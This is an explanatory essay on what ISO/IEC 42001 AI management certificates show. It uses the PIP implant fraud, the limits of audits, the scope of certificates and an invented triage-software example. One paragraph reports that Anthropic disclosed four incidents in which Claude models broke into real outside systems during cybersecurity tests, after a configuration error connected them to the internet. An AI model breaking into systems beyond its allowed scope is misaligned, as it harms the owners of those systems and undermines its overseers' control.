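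Customers influence how seriously a certified company follows a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that how far certified firms in China complied depended on their own abilities, their customers' preferences and monitoring, and the penalties the firms expected. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms, also links outside pressure to how seriously companies take the standard, though the relationship may not be proportional. A buyer who only asks for a certificate is likely to get weaker compliance than one who also visits the supplier.

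Auditors are supposed to catch superficial compliance, but the company they audit pays them. Boiral and colleagues cite studies that questioned the professionalism of some Chinese certifiers and described them as driven by profit. Only 5% of the 94 papers they reviewed included the views of outsiders such as consultants and government officials.

### The PIP breast implants

An approved quality system can fail badly, as it did at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. European law required an independent body to approve the system before PIP could sell its implants, and later to examine their design as well. The German firm TÜV Rheinland did both. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

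TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. Its auditors examined the quality system and the design documents. They did not inspect business records, which might have shown that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and they did not have any implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that he had ordered staff to hide evidence from the auditors.

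French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women around the world had received them. A British expert review in 2012 found PIP implants two to six times as likely as others to rupture or leak, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

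In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bodies certifying medical device makers, as TÜV Rheinland did, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a product might break the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires surprise audits of the manufacturers these bodies certify at least once every five years, including tests of product samples.

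Most companies with a quality certificate are not frauds, so the PIP case is weak evidence of how often certification fails, but it does show what an audit of documents can miss. A dishonest software company could show its auditor excellent test results for one triage model and sell hospitals a cheaper one. The auditor could discover this by running the same test cases on the version hospitals use. That would take less effort than testing breast implants, but an auditor who only checks that the company has a testing procedure would have no reason to do it.

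### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO's annual survey counts certificates for its main management standards. *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification company GlobalSTD, gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers. Certifiers' announcements cannot supply the missing figures, because they advertise new clients and do not report how many companies applied, failed or later let a certificate lapse.

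Known certificate holders include some of the largest AI companies. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Google's cloud business and Microsoft have since obtained theirs. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and lists IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. In March 2026 BSI announced that it had certified Saudi Arabia's standards body, SASO, which uses AI to check data in its laboratories.

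The earliest certificates came before ISO published its rules for auditors of AI management in July 2025. Buyers have less assurance that the auditors for these certificates knew much about AI, though the certificates are not necessarily worse.

A company's name on such a list also tells readers little about what the auditors examined, because each company sets the scope of its own management system. Amazon's first certificate covered four services: one that gives customers access to AI models, an assistant for office staff, and tools that read documents and transcribe speech. It did not cover Amazon's other uses of AI, such as recommending products or running warehouse robots. Microsoft's certificate also covered specific named products at first.

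A certificate's scope matters most after an accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it may not have covered the tests, since a scope based on customer products could leave out internal research. Even if it did cover them, four incidents at one certified company could not show whether certification had made them more or less likely.

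### What early adopters expected

The AI Standards Hub, a British programme run by the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, has published accounts of businesses adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Adams reports in *Lessons from businesses on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 in practice* that most expected the standard to fit easily with what they already had. Many followed ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001, which share its structure, and wanted to use it to find gaps in their existing policies. Many expected to comply with the "spirit" of the standard without building a new management system.

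Adding AI to an existing information security system is a reasonable way to save money, but it may also lead to superficial adoption. A company can put AI on its risk list, assign somebody to it and still know very little about how often its model is wrong. The businesses that spoke to BSI were worried about this. They said they had few benchmarks for judging AI risks, and some did not know how to assess the AI in products they bought from suppliers.

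The account comes from BSI, which sells the standard and certifies companies against it. It gives neither the number of businesses nor any measurements of their AI systems. It is useful evidence of what adopters found difficult, but not of whether their AI became safer.

No published study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to compare error rates or accidents at certified and uncertified companies. This is partly because too little time has passed. Even five years after ISO 14001 came out, King and colleagues thought it was too early to judge certificates. A bigger obstacle is the lack of a common measure. American factories reported their toxic waste in the same way to the same agency, but no government collects the error rates of hospitals' triage software.

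### The case for starting with processes

Supporters of process standards can cite King and colleagues' finding that management systems were associated with less pollution. If the same is true of AI, process requirements should reduce accidents even for systems that nobody yet knows how to test, whether or not certification adds any further benefit.

Immature science is a weaker reason for relying on management standards where tests exist. Fort reports that NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards lists shared methods for testing and evaluating AI models as urgent and ready for standardisation, but techniques for understanding how models reach their answers as needing more basic research. Hospitals can test triage software, for example, so a regulator can't cite immature science as the reason for offering only a management standard for it.

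Process standards can also help regulators set limits. A health ministry that wants to cap how many urgent patients AI software misses needs to know how well current software performs, and hospitals that already record their misses could tell it. But the ministry would have to ask for the records, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not oblige a hospital to publish them or send them to a regulator. *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), the Pacific Institute's two-year investigation of ISO 14001, similarly described that standard as a potentially excellent management tool, but warned that it was not designed as a policy instrument and could be counterproductive without transparency and accountability.

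### How a useful certificate can mislead buyers

Critics of certification can accept that it has some effect. In another invented example, 30% of uncertified suppliers sell triage software that misses 20% of urgent patients, and the rest sell software that misses 2%. Certification cuts the share of suppliers selling the worse software to 20%. A hospital with 5,000 urgent patients a year can also run its own test, which detects nine out of ten bad products and lets it buy a good one instead.

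| What the hospital does | Chance of ending up with bad software | Extra patients missed a year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from an uncertified supplier after testing | 3% | 27 |
| Buys from a certified supplier without testing | 20% | 180 |
| Buys from a certified supplier after testing | 2% | 18 |

The certificate does some good if the hospital keeps testing. If the hospital treats the certificate as a substitute for testing, it misses more than six times as many extra patients as it would have without one. It is unknown how often buyers make this mistake with AI, but surgeons and patients who relied on PIP's official approval had little reason to test the implants themselves.

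King and colleagues give a further reason for caution, based on an economic theory about university degrees. Employers can use degrees to identify capable people, even if students learn nothing, provided that capable people find a degree easier to get and weaker students don't find it worth the effort. Buyers could use a safety certificate to identify safe companies in the same way, but only if less safe companies didn't seek one. The more a management standard helps less safe companies improve, the stronger their reason to certify, and the less a buyer can learn from the certificate about which companies are already safe.

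Lawmakers can make the same mistake as buyers. Montana's legislators replaced a shutdown requirement with a requirement for a risk management policy, the clearest case so far of a process rule displacing a stricter one for AI. They did so for their own reasons, and a management standard doesn't have to displace stricter rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, adopted ISO 13485 for medical devices and kept its separate checks on the devices.

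The EU may produce better evidence on certification. From December 2027, companies that supply high-risk AI for uses such as emergency triage will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Researchers could then compare certified and uncertified suppliers, if they also knew how many patients each product had assessed. The totals could still mislead them, because a certified company that monitors its software well may report deaths that a careless competitor never notices.
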